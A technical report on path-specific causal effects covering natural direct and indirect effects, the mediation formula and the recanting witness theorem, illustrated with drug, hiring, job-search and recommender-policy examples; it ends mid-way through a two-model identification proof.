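# Path-specific causal effects: when they can be identified, and whether they can constrain learned policies

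## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's causal effect on another that travels along chosen routes. A doctor might want to know how much of a drug's effect on survival would remain if the drug caused no side effects. An ordinary clinical trial does not measure this, because it compares patients who take the drug with patients who do not, and the difference combines the drug's action on the disease with any harm or benefit from its side effects. Discrimination law raises a similar question when it asks whether an applicant's sex influenced a hiring decision other than through qualifications. In machine learning, designers may want a system to raise its score by some routes but not others.

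*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. All of these, including AZT itself but not the headaches, affect survival directly. Most of what follows needs only three variables: A for the drug, M for pneumonia and Y for survival. The drug affects survival both directly (A → Y) and through pneumonia (A → M → Y). Pneumonia is therefore a mediator, a variable on a causal path between a cause and its outcome. "Directly" means only "not through any other variable in the model", so the arrow A → Y may stand for a long chain of biochemistry that the model leaves out.

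### The model and its graph

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and a random background term, together with a probability distribution over the background terms. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, give the equations for exactly this three-variable case. With U for the background terms they are:

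A = f_A(U_A)

M = f_M(A, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

The term U_M covers whatever else determines whether a patient gets pneumonia, such as age or the state of the lungs. The three background terms together determine every other value, so each setting of them represents one patient, and the only randomness is in which patient is drawn. In each equation, the quantities on the right determine the one on the left. As Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, algebra would let one rearrange an equation for a symptom so that the disease appeared to depend on the symptom, and the arrows in a graph are there to rule out that reading.

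The graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, and a directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. An arrow from A to M therefore allows the drug to have a direct effect on pneumonia but doesn't require one, while leaving it out would rule that effect out. The models here have no cycles, so no variable is an indirect cause of itself.

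One further requirement makes the equations causal: each function has to stay the same when somebody changes another one. An intervention relies on this. To set the drug to the value a, written do(A = a), one deletes f_A, puts the constant a in its place and keeps the other two functions and the distribution of background terms. The value that Y takes in the altered model is the potential response Y(a). For a single patient it works out as

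Y(a) = f_Y(a, M(a), U_Y), where M(a) = f_M(a, U_M).

The drug's value affects Y both directly and through pneumonia. Intervening on both the drug and pneumonia gives Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, U_Y), which no longer depends on the patient's own tendency to pneumonia.

### Observation, experiment and counterfactual

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model of a drug and survival to show how much the answers to associational, interventional and counterfactual questions can differ. In the model, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Hypertension occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in no others. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients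 and 30% of the others survive.

In observational data from this clinic, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. The drug looks excellent because most of the people who receive it are resistant. If everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. These are experimental quantities, and they reverse the observational ranking. A randomised trial finds them by physically carrying out the intervention that do(A = a) represents, replacing the doctors' prescribing rule with a coin toss unrelated to the patient.

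The remaining kind of question is about what would have happened otherwise. Among the patients who went untreated and died, how many would have lived had they taken the drug? In this model the answer is about 2%, the few resistant patients who did not get it. To calculate this, we run the same background terms through the original equations and through a version with the drug fixed, then count the patients who die in the first and live in the second. No experiment can sample such cases, because a patient who has died untreated can no longer be given the drug. A counterfactual is a quantity of this type, which combines facts about a person with that person's response under some other condition, or combines responses under conflicting conditions.

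The question about side effects is also counterfactual, because it combines a patient's survival on the drug with the pneumonia the same patient would have had without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in almost all structural causal models, observational data are not enough to answer every experimental question, and experimental data are not enough to answer every counterfactual one. Answering the remaining questions requires additional assumptions.

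### What identification means

A quantity is identified when the available data and the stated causal assumptions together determine it uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, a quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data distribution must also agree on that quantity. The available data may be purely observational or, as in the work of Avin and colleagues on path-specific effects, may include the results of every possible experiment. Identification does not depend on sample size, because it concerns what one could learn from unlimited data.

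Much depends on the background terms. Suppose first that they are independent of one another, a case for which the literature has the name Markovian. The joint distribution of the three variables then splits into one factor per function:

P(a, m, y) = P(a) P(m | a) P(y | a, m)

An intervention removes the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the other factors unchanged. For do(A = a), the distribution of pneumonia and survival is P(m | a) P(y | a, m), and summing over m gives P(y | a). So in this model, simply comparing people who take the drug with people who don't gives its causal effect. Intervening on both A and M gives P(y | a, m) in the same way. Pearl states the general result that if a model has no cycles and its background terms are independent, observational data identify the effect of every intervention. The data must contain the relevant combinations of values, and the result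 does not extend to every counterfactual.

In semi-Markovian models, the background terms can depend on each other because something unmeasured affects two of the variables. The graph shows this hidden common cause as a two-headed arrow. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, where a patient's age U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, affects both the prescription and the recovery. The oldest fifth of patients receive treatment 0 and everyone else receives treatment 1. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η = 0.2, nobody observed on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. Yet if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if it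 gave everyone treatment 1.

A different model can produce the same records. A second clinic could use a lottery to assign treatment 1 to four patients in five and treatment 0 to the rest. Suppose a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recover, for reasons unrelated to the lottery, and none of those on treatment 0 do. The share of patients in each combination of treatment and outcome is the same as in the first clinic, but here treatment 1 is better by 25 percentage points. An analyst who sees only treatments and outcomes, and cannot rule out a hidden common cause, cannot tell the two clinics apart however many patients they observe, so the effect is not identified.

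A hidden common cause does not always prevent identification, and graphical rules can be used to determine when it does. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives a complete characterisation of the cases in which a causal query can be computed. Randomising the drug removes confounding between the drug and pneumonia or survival, but not between pneumonia and survival. If general frailty makes patients more likely to catch pneumonia and to die, a perfect trial of AZT still measures the drug's overall effect on survival. But a comparison of the drug and no drug *among patients with pneumonia* can be biased, since the patients who get pneumonia without the drug may be frailer than those who get it with the drug. This confounding is an obstacle to any attempt to separate the routes by which the drug affects survival.

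### Total and controlled direct effects

The total effect of changing the drug from a reference value a′ to a is the average of the difference between two potential responses:

TE = E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]

Pneumonia is free to respond as it will. This is what a trial of the drug measures, and it is the right quantity for deciding whether to prescribe the drug under existing conditions. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value m for everybody:

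CDE(m) = E[Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)]

Fixing M blocks the path A → M → Y, so changing A can affect Y only through A → Y. An experiment that randomises both A and M identifies this controlled direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's controlled direct effect both with and without aspirin.

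The total effect and the controlled direct effect can differ a great deal. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If recovery is scored as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug for this patient is 1. The controlled direct effect is 0 if aspirin is withheld and 1 if it is given, so there is no single "direct effect" to report until someone chooses the level of aspirin.

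Choosing the level of M well doesn't settle the question about side effects either. Setting pneumonia to "absent" for everyone removes pneumonia from every cause, whereas a manufacturer who removed the side effect would remove only the pneumonia that the drug causes. Pearl makes the same point about a drug that causes headaches, since people also get headaches for other reasons. Removing the side effect means disabling only the arrow from the drug to M, and no setting of M does that.

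The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Isolating A → M → Y in the same way would require blocking A → Y by holding a variable constant while the drug varies, but there is no variable on that arrow. Holding M constant blocks the indirect path instead, and holding A constant removes the variation in the drug whose effect we want to measure. Keeping A fixed and changing M measures the effect of pneumonia on survival, regardless of how much pneumonia the drug causes.

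Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in a linear model, but can fail in a nonlinear one. If M = dA + U_M and Y = cA + bM + U_Y, a one-unit change in the drug has total effect c + bd and controlled direct effect c for every value of m. The difference, bd, is the product of the two coefficients along the indirect path. Now let Y = A × M, and let M equal 1 for every patient, with or without the drug. The total effect is 1 and the controlled direct effect at m = 0 is 0, so subtraction gives an "indirect effect" of 1 even though the drug has no effect on M. This difference reflects the interaction between drug and mediator and the arbitrary choice of m. Holding the mediator at the value each patient would have had without the drug, M(a′), avoids this problem and leads to the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)) and to natural and path-specific effects.

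### A policy as one of the functions

The function f_A, which so far has stood for doctors' habits or a coin toss, can also stand for a rule that a person designs or a machine learns. A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, and in a structural causal model it takes the place of the function that computes the action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this with a model in which every variable except the decision has a function. Supplying a policy for the decision gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning. The policy may use its own random term, so it need not always choose the same action in the same situation. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the variables designated as utility.

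Their running example has the same three-variable structure as the drug example. A recommender system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how often the user clicks. Training this system changes only the function that selects posts. It does not change how a given post affects a given user's opinions, or how posts and opinions produce clicks. The values of opinions and clicks will still shift, because they depend on the posts. Anything the posts do not influence, such as the interests the user arrived with, keeps the same distribution under every policy.

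Everitt and colleagues call replacing one function with another a soft intervention, whereas do(A = a) replaces the function with a constant. A training update to a policy is a soft intervention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also treats a policy as a structural function, and it lets the replacement depend on different variables from the original, so withholding an input from a policy counts as an intervention too. The single-decision version of the model covers supervised learning, and it covers sequential problems if one treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

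We assume that training the policy leaves the other functions unchanged, which is the same assumption about the world that made the equations causal. It fails if users find out how the recommender works and click differently as a result, because the function for clicks then changes along with the policy. A correct model would need to include users' knowledge of the system as another variable with its own arrows. Even when the assumption holds, training on expected clicks does not distinguish between the paths by which the policy affects clicks. A click gained by shifting a user's opinions counts as much as one that comes from interests the user already had.

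## How an effect along chosen paths is defined

We isolate one route from a cause to an outcome by comparing two potential responses that differ only in the value of the cause used along that route. For the drug's direct route, we change the drug while holding each patient's pneumonia at the value it would have without the drug, M(a′).

### Natural direct and indirect effects

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the average result of that change:

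NDE = E[Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) leaves the drug at its reference value and gives each patient the pneumonia status that the drug would have produced:

NIE = E[Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

Since Y(a′) is the same as Y(a′, M(a′)), each formula changes only one of the two arguments. The value M(a′) can differ from patient to patient. When we compute the natural direct effect, a frail patient who would have caught pneumonia without the drug still has it, while a patient who would have caught it only because of the drug does not. A manufacturer needs this comparison when considering a version of the drug without the side effect.

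Pearl applies both definitions to hiring, with "male" as the reference value of sex and qualifications as the mediator. The natural direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women and employers still treated them as men.

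The natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero when the total effect is not. This can happen with the earlier patient, who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it measures the effect of the drug without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is not zero, because the patient recovers with the drug and not without it.

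### A worked example

A small model shows where the missing part goes. Let A be 0 without the drug and 1 with it, and let

M = A

Y = 2A + 3M + 4AM

where Y is a health score. There are no background terms, so every patient responds in the same way and we don't need averages. Write s for the value of A that enters Y directly and t for the value that enters M. Then

Y(s, M(t)) = 2s + 3t + 4st

which gives four possible scores:

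| | M as it is without the drug (t = 0) | M as it is with the drug (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct arrow carries 0 (s = 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Direct arrow carries 1 (s = 1) | 2 | 9 |

With no drug as the reference, the total effect is 9 − 0 = 9. The natural direct effect is 2 − 0 = 2 and the natural indirect effect is 3 − 0 = 3. These add up to 5, and the remaining 4 points of the total effect come from the term 4AM, which contributes only when both arrows carry the new value.

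Now suppose everyone takes the drug and we want to know what would happen if they stopped. The reference value is 1, and the total effect of stopping is −9. The natural direct effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1) = 3 − 9 = −6, and the natural indirect effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1) = 2 − 9 = −7. These add up to −13 rather than −9 because both effects include the 4 interaction points, which neither effect includes when the reference value is 0.

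A claim such as "a third of the drug's effect goes through M" is incomplete unless it states the reference value. The same equations give an indirect share of 3/9 for starting the drug and 7/9 for stopping it.

Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here that is 3 − (−6) = 9. The relation also holds with "direct" and "indirect" swapped, which gives 2 − (−7) = 9. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of each effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

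### Where the interaction goes

The simplest way to deal with the remaining 4 points is to report them separately. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, splits the total effect into direct, indirect and interactive parts. The interactive part, or mediated interaction, has a formula of its own, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives in terms of nested counterfactuals:

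Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In the example this is 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4.

Anyone who wants only two parts has to add the interaction to one of them. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who introduced these splits in 1992, used "pure" for an effect without the interaction and "total" for an effect that includes it:

| Contrast | Robins and Greenland's name | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
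| Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | Pure direct effect | 2 |
| Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) | Total direct effect | 6 |
| Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | Pure indirect effect | 3 |
| Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | Total indirect effect | 7 |

The drug's total effect always equals the pure effect of one kind, direct or indirect, plus the total effect of the other kind. In this example, 2 + 7 and 6 + 3 both equal 9.

The word "natural" has caused some confusion. Everyone seems to agree on the direct effect, and Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, treat the "pure" and "natural" direct effects as the same quantity. But "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, which is 3 for this drug. Steen and Vansteelandt use it for the total indirect effect, which is 7, so that their natural direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect.

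From here on, this report uses "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect" in Pearl's sense. Both start from the reference value, and neither includes the mediated interaction. An indirect effect that includes it is called a total indirect effect.

Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose the risk of death is 10% when neither the direct arrow nor the route through M carries the new value, 20% when only the direct arrow does, 30% when only the route through M does, and 60% when both do. In percentage points, the separate effects are 10 and 20 and the joint effect is 50, so the interaction is 20. As ratios, the separate effects are 2 and 3 and the joint effect is 6, which is their product, so there is no interaction.

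The natural direct effect can also include a different interaction, between the drug and a mediator that would have been present anyway. In a modified version of the worked example, a quarter of patients have M = 1 with or without the drug, while everyone else still has M = A. The drug's direct effect is 9 − 3 = 6 for that quarter and 2 for the others, so the average natural direct effect is 3. The controlled direct effect at m = 0 is still 2. In his later four-way decomposition, VanderWeele calls the difference of 1 the "reference interaction". The total effect of 8.25 is the sum of a controlled direct effect of 2, a reference interaction of 1, a mediated interaction of 3 and a pure indirect effect of 2.25. The division between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction depends on which level of m the analyst picks, but their sum, the natural direct effect, does not.

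### Pearl's definition for any set of paths

With more than one mediator, natural effects can be too coarse. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job search skills and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. Let A be the invitation, L a person's confidence in their own abilities, M re-employment and Y depressive symptoms. The workshop may affect symptoms by four routes:

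- A → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → M → Y

The natural indirect effect through M combines the two routes that end in M → Y. Suppose we want only A → L → M → Y, in which the workshop raises confidence, confidence helps people find work, and work improves their mood. We can't isolate this route by holding L or M constant, because both have to vary along it.

Pearl changes the inputs of the model's functions without fixing any variables. The arrows that make up the selected paths form an edge subgraph g. In each function, inputs that arrive along arrows in g stay as they are, and every other input takes the value it would have had for the same person under A = a′. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing A from a′ to a in this modified model.

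For A → L → M → Y, the modified functions are:

L = f_L(A, U_L)

M = f_M(a′, L, U_M)

Y = f_Y(a′, L(a′), M, U_Y)

If A = a′, every input has its reference value and the outcome is Y(a′), as in the original model. If A = a, confidence becomes L(a), re-employment becomes M(a′, L(a)), and the outcome becomes Y(a′, L(a′), M(a′, L(a))). The path-specific effect is therefore

E[Y(a′, L(a′), M(a′, L(a))) − Y(a′)]

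Here confidence (L) is set to L(a) as a cause of re-employment but to L(a′) as a direct cause of symptoms, so L is a recanting witness.

In a linear model, this definition gives the product of the coefficients along the path. Let L = 2A, M = A + 3L and Y = A + L + 5M, and suppose A changes from 0 to 1. Along A → L → M → Y, L rises to 2. M rises to 6, since its direct input from A stays at 0, and Y rises to 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. The effects along the other three paths are 1, 2 and 5, and the four effects add up to the total effect of 38.

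The natural effects are special cases of path-specific effects. In the three-variable drug model, choosing only the arrow A → Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing A → M and M → Y gives the natural indirect effect.

### Edge interventions and recursive substitution

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, reach the same quantities by extending the definition of an intervention. An ordinary intervention gives A the same value in every function that depends on it, while an edge intervention can give A a different value for each arrow leaving it. Assigning a to A → Y and a′ to A → M produces Y(a, M(a′)), the first term of the natural direct effect.

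Their physical example of this is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking affected cardiovascular disease only through nicotine, then for cardiovascular disease alone, smoking such a cigarette would be equivalent to not smoking. They recommend discussing edge interventions only when one can conceive, at least in principle, of assigning part of a treatment separately in this way.

An edge intervention on A is enough when the selected paths and the excluded ones leave A by different arrows. It can't separate A → L → M → Y from A → L → Y, because both begin with A → L. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen handle such cases with path interventions, which assign a value to A along one whole path. Path interventions can also express some selections that Pearl's subgraphs cannot. If two selected paths cross at W, any subgraph that contains both also contains the paths that switch from one to the other at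 W.

Recursive substitution turns a set of paths into a nested counterfactual by working backwards from Y. At each variable, we write down its direct causes. When we reach A, we write a if the route just traced is selected and a′ if it isn't. For any other cause, we write its name and repeat the procedure for its own causes.

Suppose the selected path in the job-search example is A → M → Y, the effect of the workshop on employment other than through confidence. The direct causes of Y are A, L and M:

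- The route A → Y is excluded, so the first argument is a′.
- L depends on A, and the route A → L → Y is excluded, so the second argument is L(a′).
- M depends on A and L. The route A → M → Y is selected and A → L → M → Y is excluded, so the third argument is M(a, L(a′)).

The result is Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a′))). Subtracting Y(a′) from this and averaging gives the path-specific effect. Avin and colleagues prove that every effect defined by Pearl's modified model has an equivalent counterfactual formula in the original model, at least when the variables have finitely many values.

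The choice of reference value matters more with several paths. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of the effect along each of the four routes, since each of the other three can carry either a or a′. Pearl's definition uses the version in which they all carry a′. In general, these four effects do not sum to the total effect, so dividing one by their sum does not give its share of the total. To get parts that sum to the total effect, an analyst can switch the routes one at a time from a′ to a and record the change at each step. But there are 24 possible orders, and they can give different answers when there are interactions.

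### An excluded edge still carries its reference value

The arrows on an excluded path stay in the graph. Avin and colleagues describe a blocked arrow as one that keeps working at the level it would have had if the patient had received no AZT. Pearl gives the example of a firm that considers hiding a decision from a competitor. The natural direct effect is what the decision achieves when the competitor stays in the market and behaves as it would have if the firm had not made the decision. If the firm instead bluffs the competitor into believing in a decision it has not made, the effect of the bluff is a natural indirect effect.

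Deleting an arrow can give a different result from assigning it a reference value. In the earlier example, Y = 2A + 3M + 4AM. If the drug is the reference (a′ = 1) and A → Y is excluded, the function for Y always uses A = 1, so Y = 2 + 7M. Stopping the drug changes M from 1 to 0 and lowers Y by 7. Deleting the terms that contain A would instead leave Y = 3M, and Y would fall by 3. With a reference value of 0, both procedures give Y = 3M, so they are easy to confuse.

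When an excluded arrow starts further downstream, the value it carries can differ between people. If L → Y is excluded in the job-search example, each person's symptoms still depend on the confidence that person would have had after receiving the booklet.

This affects which real policies the definition describes. Pearl suggests that a ban on asking applicants about their gender would block the direct path to hiring if the employer had no other indication of it. Any remaining difference between men and women would come from qualifications. But the formula for the natural indirect effect sets the gender input to the employer's rule to "male" for every applicant, and an employer who doesn't know an applicant's gender need not assume the applicant is a man. Suppose the worked example describes hiring scores, with A = 0 for men. If the employer responds to the ban by averaging the scores it would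 have given a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the score becomes 1 + 5M. The difference due to qualifications is then 5, whereas the natural indirect effect is 3.

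## When experiments determine a path-specific effect

No trial can make a patient's survival respond as if they took a drug while their pneumonia responds as if they did not. An analyst can still calculate some path-specific effects by combining ordinary experiments, in which each patient either gets the drug or does not. Whether this works depends on the causal graph and the paths selected.

### The mediation formula

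Take Y(a, M(a′)), the survival of a patient who takes the drug but has the pneumonia status they would have had without it. Assume for now that the background terms are independent, so that nothing unmeasured affects two of the variables. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, shows how to reduce this quantity to two experiments. We first split the probability according to the value m that pneumonia would take without the drug:

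P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(a, m) = y and M(a′) = m)

No experiment measures the terms of this sum, because each one concerns the same patient with and without the drug. But Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, U_Y) differs between patients only because of U_Y, and M(a′) = f_M(a′, U_M) differs only because of U_M. The two background terms are independent, so the two potential responses are independent as well, and we can multiply their probabilities:

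P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(a, m) = y) P(M(a′) = m)

An experiment that randomises both the drug and pneumonia gives the first factor, and a trial of the drug alone gives the second.

In practice, the mediator and the outcome usually share some causes, such as frailty. If we have measured these causes, X, and the treatment does not affect them, we can do the same calculation within each group of similar patients and then average over the groups. With no other common causes, observational data are enough:

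P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_{x,m} P(y | a, m, x) P(m | a′, x) P(x)

This is the mediation formula. In the job-search trial, Steen and Vansteelandt consider it essential to adjust for how depressed people were beforehand, since this strongly predicts their later symptoms and probably also affects whether they find work.

Suppose that half the patients in a drug trial are frail, and that frailty is the only common cause of pneumonia and survival:

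| | Pneumonia without the drug | Pneumonia with the drug | Survival on the drug, no pneumonia | Survival on the drug, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 10% | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Frail | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |

If the drug caused no pneumonia, 94% of the non-frail patients taking it would survive (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85%), as would 68% of the frail patients (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%), so 81% would survive overall. In the trial, 77% of patients on the drug survive, so the side effect lowers survival by 4 percentage points. An analyst who left out frailty would get 82.6% instead of 81%, and would blame the side effect for some deaths that were due to frailty.

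For average outcomes, the formula gives both natural effects:

NDE = Σ_{x,m} (E[Y | a, m, x] − E[Y | a′, m, x]) P(m | a′, x) P(x)

NIE = Σ_{x,m} E[Y | a′, m, x] (P(m | a, x) − P(m | a′, x)) P(x)

### The recanting witness theorem

The mediation formula fails if the treatment affects X. In the job-search trial, confidence (L) affects both re-employment (M) and symptoms (Y), so it looks like something to adjust for. But the workshop changes people's confidence, and as Steen and Vansteelandt point out, adjusting for L would block A → L → M → Y, which is part of the effect through re-employment. The natural direct effect, which here means the effect by every route that avoids re-employment, depends on

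Y(a, L(a), M(a′, L(a′)))

This contains both L(a) and L(a′), the same person's confidence after the workshop and after the booklet. Both values come from the function f_L with the same background term U_L, so we can't treat them as independent. We would need to know how many people have each combination of the two values, but we observe only one value per person in the trial.

Confidence is a recanting witness here. Avin and colleagues chose the name because such a variable changes its story: it behaves as if the treatment had one value along one path and another value along another. In their definition, a variable R other than the treatment is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of the following:

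- a selected path from the treatment to R
- a selected path from R to the outcome
- an excluded path from R to the outcome

They prove that, if there are no unmeasured common causes, the results of all possible experiments identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. For natural direct and indirect effects, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) simplifies this condition to the requirement that the treatment not cause any confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

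Only half of the theorem holds when there may be unmeasured common causes. A recanting witness still rules out identification, because allowing hidden causes only adds to the models that could have produced the data. But the absence of a witness no longer guarantees identification. For example, the graph A → M → Y with A → Y has no recanting witness, but if unmeasured frailty affects both pneumonia (M) and survival (Y), then Y(a, m) and M(a′) are dependent. The next section explains recanting districts, which deal with this case.

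Without unmeasured common causes, observational data identify the effect of every intervention, so experiments add nothing when an effect is identified. Experiments matter for the negative result, that a researcher could not determine the effect even by running every possible experiment. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) points out that criteria of this kind also assume that researchers can observe any variable in the graph. The theorem does not restrict the form of the functions, and linear models are an exception to it.

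The same variable can be a witness for one effect and not for another. The effect of the workshop along A → M → Y uses Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a′))), where confidence has its booklet value throughout, so L is not a witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies this effect in a graph of the same shape. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) switches the four routes from a to a′ one at a time, in this order:

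| Route switched | Counterfactual after the switch | Is the route's effect identified? |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | Y(a′, L(a), M(a, L(a))) | Yes |
| A → L → Y | Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a))) | No |
| A → L → M → Y | Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a′))) | No |
| A → M → Y | Y(a′, L(a′), M(a′, L(a′))) | Yes |

Only the second counterfactual contains both L(a) and L(a′), but the effect of each route through L depends on it. The sum of these two effects is identified because the second counterfactual cancels out. So we could learn from a trial how much of the workshop's effect goes through confidence, but not how much of that part also goes through finding work.

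### Painkillers and antibiotics in the AZT example

The AZT graph contains both kinds of case. Write A for AZT, P for pneumonia, B for antibiotics, H for headaches, K for painkillers and S for survival. Four paths lead from AZT to survival:

- A → S
- A → P → S
- A → P → B → S
- A → H → K → S

For the effect through painkillers, we select A → H → K → S. No variable on this path also has an excluded path to survival, so there is no recanting witness. The nested counterfactual is S(a′, K(a)), the survival of a patient who does not take AZT but takes painkillers as if they did. We calculate its distribution as in the mediation formula:

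P(S(a′, K(a)) = s) = Σ_k P(S(a′, k) = s) P(K(a) = k)

Suppose that in a trial of AZT, 20% of patients take painkillers without AZT and 50% take them with it. In a second experiment, researchers randomise painkillers among patients not taking AZT, and 80% survive without painkillers and 70% with them. The effect of AZT through painkillers is then 0.3 × (70% − 80%), or −3 percentage points.

For the effect through antibiotics, we select A → P → B → S. Pneumonia is now a recanting witness, because it affects antibiotics along the selected path and survival along the excluded arrow P → S. The nested counterfactual S(a′, P(a′), B(P(a))) describes a patient who has the pneumonia status they would have without AZT, but takes the antibiotics they would take with AZT.

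The method used for painkillers doesn't work for antibiotics. We can't multiply the distributions of S(a′, b) and B(a), because both variables depend on the background term U_P: S(a′, b) depends on whether the patient would get pneumonia without AZT, and B(a) depends on whether the same patient would get it with AZT.

This can make a large difference. Suppose 20% of patients get pneumonia without AZT and 50% get it with AZT, and patients take antibiotics if and only if they have pneumonia. Among patients who are not taking AZT, antibiotics raise survival by 30 percentage points in those with pneumonia and lower it by 2 points in everyone else. At least two explanations fit these pneumonia rates:

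- AZT causes pneumonia in 30% of patients and prevents it in none. These 30% take antibiotics for an illness they don't have in the nested counterfactual, so the effect is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 points.
- AZT causes pneumonia in 50% of patients and prevents it in the 20% who would otherwise have had it. In the nested counterfactual, those 20% have pneumonia but go without antibiotics, so the effect is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−30) = −7 points.

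A trial measures the two rates of pneumonia but can't tell us how many patients would have it under both conditions.

Avin and colleagues wanted to study harmful interactions between AZT and antibiotics. They considered comparing the total effect of AZT with the effect it would have if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a witness in this comparison too, so experiments can't determine the result. They can determine the result of the corresponding comparison for painkillers.

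### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

To prove that a recanting witness rules out identification, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree on every experiment and disagree on a path-specific effect. Let Z, the cause, be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let R be another binary variable, with a background term U_R that is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The models differ only in the value of R when Z = 0:

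| U_R | R(0) in the first model | R(0) in the second model | R(1) in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R = 1 has probability 2/3 when an experiment sets Z = 0 and probability 1/3 when it sets Z = 1. The models also give the same observational distribution, in which Z = 0 occurs with R = 0 in 1/6 of cases and with R = 1 in 1/3, while Z = 1 occurs with R = 0 in 1/3 and with R = 1 in 1/6. An experiment that sets R doesn't distinguish the models either, because Z is still a fair coin toss in both.

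The models do differ in the joint distribution of R(0) and R(1). In the first model, changing Z from 0 to 1 always changes R, which rises from 0 to 1 in a third of cases and falls from 1 to 0 in the rest. In the second model, the same change leaves R at 1 in a third of cases, lowers it from 1 to 0 in a third, and leaves it at 0 in a third.

We now add two variables, V and Y, with the same functions in both models. Let V = R, and let Y be 1 if V is 1, if R is 1, or if a separate fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The two models still give the same results in every experiment, including those that set V or Y, because in any one experiment R responds to a single value of Z, and R's distribution under that value is the same in both models.

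We want the effect of Z = 1 against Z = 0 along Z → R → V → Y, with the arrow R → Y excluded. R is a recanting witness. Along the selected path V takes the value R(1), while the excluded arrow carries R(0), so Y is 1 if R(1) is 1, R(0) is 1 or the coin lands heads. In the reference case, Y is 1 if R(0) is 1 or the coin lands heads. The probability that Y = 1 for each value of U_R is:

| U_R | First model, reference | First model, path changed | Second model, reference | Second model, path changed |
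|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

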